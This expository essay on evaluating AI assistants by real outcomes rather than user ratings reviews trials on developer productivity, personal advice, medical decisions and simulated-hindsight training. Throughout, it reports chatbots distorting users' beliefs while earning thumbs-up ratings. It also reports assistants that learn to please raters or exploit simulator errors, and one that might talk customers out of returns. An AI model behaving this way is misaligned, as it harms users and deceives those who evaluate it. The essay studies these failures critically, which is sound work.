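A second rating is the easiest of these to collect, and it catches some mistakes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also looked at conversations that users had rated, and found that those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual.

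Some users later returned to the same conversation and described what happened. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". A second rating would probably have been much lower than the first.

In another group of about 50 cases, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most still held the beliefs, so a second rating would probably have been as favourable as the first. Similarly, if a sycophantic chatbot convinces someone that they were right in a quarrel, they may still think so a month later.

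Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in only 0.048% of conversations, and against their own values in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never tell the chatbot. An evaluator could find these people by contacting every user, but would still miss those who never discover the mistake.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

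People can also know what happened and still misjudge whether the AI helped, because they don't see what would have happened without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that showed this. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools for each task. Tasks took about two hours on average, so the results came quickly.

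The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

They were generally decent at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. But they did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with and without AI. A satisfaction survey after the work would have shown that AI helped, even though the recorded times showed that it slowed them down.

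The finding about speed applies to early-2025 tools and to large projects that the developers already knew well. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI (95% interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new developers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The missing developers and tasks are probably the ones that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to fill in what was missing using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, which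 raises the estimated speed-up from 6% to 20%.

The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This may have biased the measured slowdown, but it doesn't explain why the programmers misjudged the tasks they did submit, unless they had their other work in mind when they answered. METR (2026) still uses surveys to study AI's effect on speed and value, but warns that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

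### Personal advice after two or three weeks

The UK AI Security Institute ran a larger trial with a longer delay. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, and the model had different instructions for each group. A ninth group talked about hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants answered a second set of questions two to three weeks later.

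In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. More than 60% followed it even when the stakes were high. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't.

People who followed advice about their hobbies also gave answers higher by the same amount, so this result is not good evidence that AI advice on personal problems helps. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later, whatever the advice is.

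Luettgau and colleagues also combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other aspects of well-being into one score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Any lasting benefit of the advice over a chat about hobbies was therefore probably small.

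The timing of the measurement mattered too. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people reported feeling happier after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, but they rated their happiness right after the activity. In the advice trial, the improvement from chatting about hobbies had faded by the follow-up.

These results don't show that GPT-4o's advice was bad. Two or three weeks is a short time to repair a career or a marriage, and the hobby group also received suggestions from a chatbot. A comparison with people who talked to a friend, or to nobody, might have had a different result.

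The trial also compared versions of the same chatbot, which is closer to what a leaderboard does. Half of the advice groups used a version that had personal details about the user. These groups followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% vs. 73.6%) and scored 0.05 points higher on well-being at the follow-up. Direct measurement can therefore detect a small difference between two versions with about a thousand people per version.

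### Medical decisions with a chatbot's help

People often trust inaccurate medical answers, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether a chatbot helps them make medical decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured those decisions in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten invented cases. Participants chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had already agreed on the right level of care for each case and listed the relevant conditions.

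Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses from each group.

When the researchers gave the full cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and clearly worse at naming a condition, which the control group had 1.76 times their odds of doing.

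GPT-4o's users were still more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, but users of the other two models were not. The participants didn't know how well they had done, so their answers reflected their impression of the conversation rather than its result.

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given all the information, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with users, who often left out important symptoms. Users then omitted many of the correct suggestions from their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to decide which to believe.

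Bean and colleagues also gave the models questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. A chatbot can answer exam questions correctly without conveying the answers to users, and evaluators can detect this only by looking at what users do.

This trial doesn't include a true delayed outcome, because nobody was ill. It replaces the user's opinion of the answer with doctors' opinion of the user's decision. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting users to mention symptoms they left out.

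In all three trials in the table, people's impressions were more favourable than the measured benefit, although only participants in the developer trial were asked about the same quantity that was measured.

| | Developers (Becker and colleagues) | Personal advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | Medical decisions (Bean and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 16 developers, 246 tasks | 2,302 adults | 1,298 adults, 2,400 responses |
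| Comparison | Tasks without AI | Chat about hobbies | Usual sources, such as web search |
| Delay | About two hours per task | Two to three weeks | None |
| What people thought | AI had cut their time by 20% | Followers rated the advice's benefit about one point higher than non-followers | GPT-4o's users were more likely to recommend chatbots for medical use |
| What the trial measured | Tasks took 19% longer | No lasting gain in well-being over the hobby group | No better choice of care, and fewer relevant conditions named |

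### Simulating the consequences

A developer can't wait three weeks for each of the thousands of comparisons that train a model. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the wait, using the same kind of shopping assistant as in their work on misleading claims:

1. A language model plays a customer, talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A model of the world works out what happens next, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed.
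3. The simulated customer learns the result and only then chooses the better of two conversations.
4. The developer trains the assistant on these choices.

Each decision received a score for its true benefit. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable product cost $600 scored 0.75.

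As Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback from a simulated customer, the customer's satisfaction rose throughout, but the true benefit fell below zero. Satisfaction and true benefit both rose when the customer learned even part of the result before judging.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, 100 for each version. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to keep the product.

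| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings are nearly equal, but people who used the one trained on immediate feedback would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. This is the most direct evidence that assistants can get equal approval when their results differ greatly, and that later ratings from the same people can reveal the difference. The evidence comes from only ten shopping scenarios, in which the researchers told people what to look for and revealed the truth within minutes, and few people who use real advice find out so clearly whether it was good.

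Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. They are right about persuasion, because if the simulator never sees the conversation, the assistant's wording can't make a simulated product turn out better.

But the assistant can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overestimates. Suppose one headache remedy helps 50% of people and another helps 30%, but the simulator predicts that the second helps 60%. Training will favour the second remedy because 60% of simulated users will report success, even though only 30% of real users will get relief. A new simulation with the same error will reproduce the result. The evaluation is then circular again, with the simulator's errors in place of the rater's.

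That danger is greatest when the assistant and the simulator were trained on similar data, because they are then likely to make the same factual errors. Liang and colleagues mostly used a larger model as the simulator but also tried the assistant's own model. In the shop, the simulator has little room for error because a table of product features determines whether a purchase is suitable, but no such table exists for medicine or careers.

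Simulated people can also behave differently from real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with GPT-4o playing the users. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users, and found different cases hard than real people did. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model, the ten simulated users either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one.

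*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) describes a similar fault in language models that play students with a particular misconception. When given feedback, they tend to drop the misconception and solve the problem from scratch. A simulated customer who gives up false beliefs this easily would make misleading answers look less harmful than they are. Developers can find such faults by comparing simulated results with real ones for at least a sample of cases.

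### How many people a comparison needs

Real outcomes are noisy, so an evaluator needs many of them. Suppose people who use model A succeed 55% of the time, for example at getting a refund, and people who use model B succeed 50% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

Here pA and pB are the success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With these success rates,

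n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.25) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560

The evaluator needs about 3,120 people, who must each use the assigned model, act on a real problem and report back. If the success rates are 52% and 50%, the total rises to about 19,600, or 9,800 per group.

The medical trial found no significant difference in the choice of care, but with 600 responses per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more. Using a chatbot could therefore still have a small benefit or a small harm.

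Good models often give the same advice, which makes them harder to compare. If A and B give different advice on only a fifth of questions, a 5-point advantage on those questions becomes a 1-point advantage overall, and the evaluator needs about 39,000 people per group. Finding the questions where they disagree and running the trial only on those costs much less, because it brings the number back to 1,560 per group. The result then applies only to those questions, but they are the ones where the choice of model matters.

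### Delay, dropout and harm

Results can arrive after people have moved on to other models. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) appeared sixteen months later. It might take decades to learn whether advice about a pension or a degree was right. Old results can still show which quick measurements predict later benefit, and an evaluator can apply those measurements to new models. But the measurements may stop predicting benefit once developers train models to score well on them.

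More participants drop out when the wait between sessions is longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of Character.AI users that lasted about a year. Only 439 of the 1,182 people who began (37.1%) completed the second survey, and the researchers had to correct statistically for those who dropped out. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants over a few weeks, partly by paying a higher rate for the second session.

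If 95% of people report back and 55% of them say the advice worked, the success rate for the whole group is between 52% and 57%, depending on what happened to the rest. If only 37.1% report back, and 55% of them say it worked, the range is 20% to 83%. Statistical corrections can narrow that range, but only by assuming something about the people who didn't report back.

Even with everyone's results, an evaluator has to separate the effect of an answer from everything else in a person's life. Assigning models at random does this on average, if the evaluator compares everyone assigned to each model. Comparing only the people who followed the advice would repeat the problem in the advice trial, where those who followed it reported feeling better whatever they had talked about.

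Ethics limits which outcomes evaluators can study. They can't knowingly give dangerous medical advice to sick people to see what happens, which is why Bean and colleagues used invented cases. Luettgau and colleagues let people discuss real problems but had software check each of GPT-4o's messages and replace any that seemed harmful. A later review judged that 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter about 1% of participants would have seen at least one. The filter was the right decision, but it meant the trial tested a safer chatbot than the one the public was using. Rare, serious harms are also the hardest to detect in a trial of a few thousand people.

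### Outcomes that are only proxies

Most outcome measures are also proxies. Becker and colleagues measured time, but a programmer may accept slower work that takes less effort. In METR's follow-up, some developers also thought the quality of their work differed with and without AI. A well-being questionnaire can miss the benefit of a good decision that makes someone unhappy for a month, such as leaving a bad relationship. The main outcome in Luettgau's trial was whether people followed the advice, which measures its influence rather than its benefit.

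Goodhart's law applies to these measures as soon as developers train on them. A shopping assistant trained to reduce returns might recommend better products, or it might learn to talk customers out of sending things back. A career adviser scored on how many people reach their goals could score well by suggesting easy goals. Developers can make these shortcuts easier to notice by measuring several outcomes and keeping some of them out of training.
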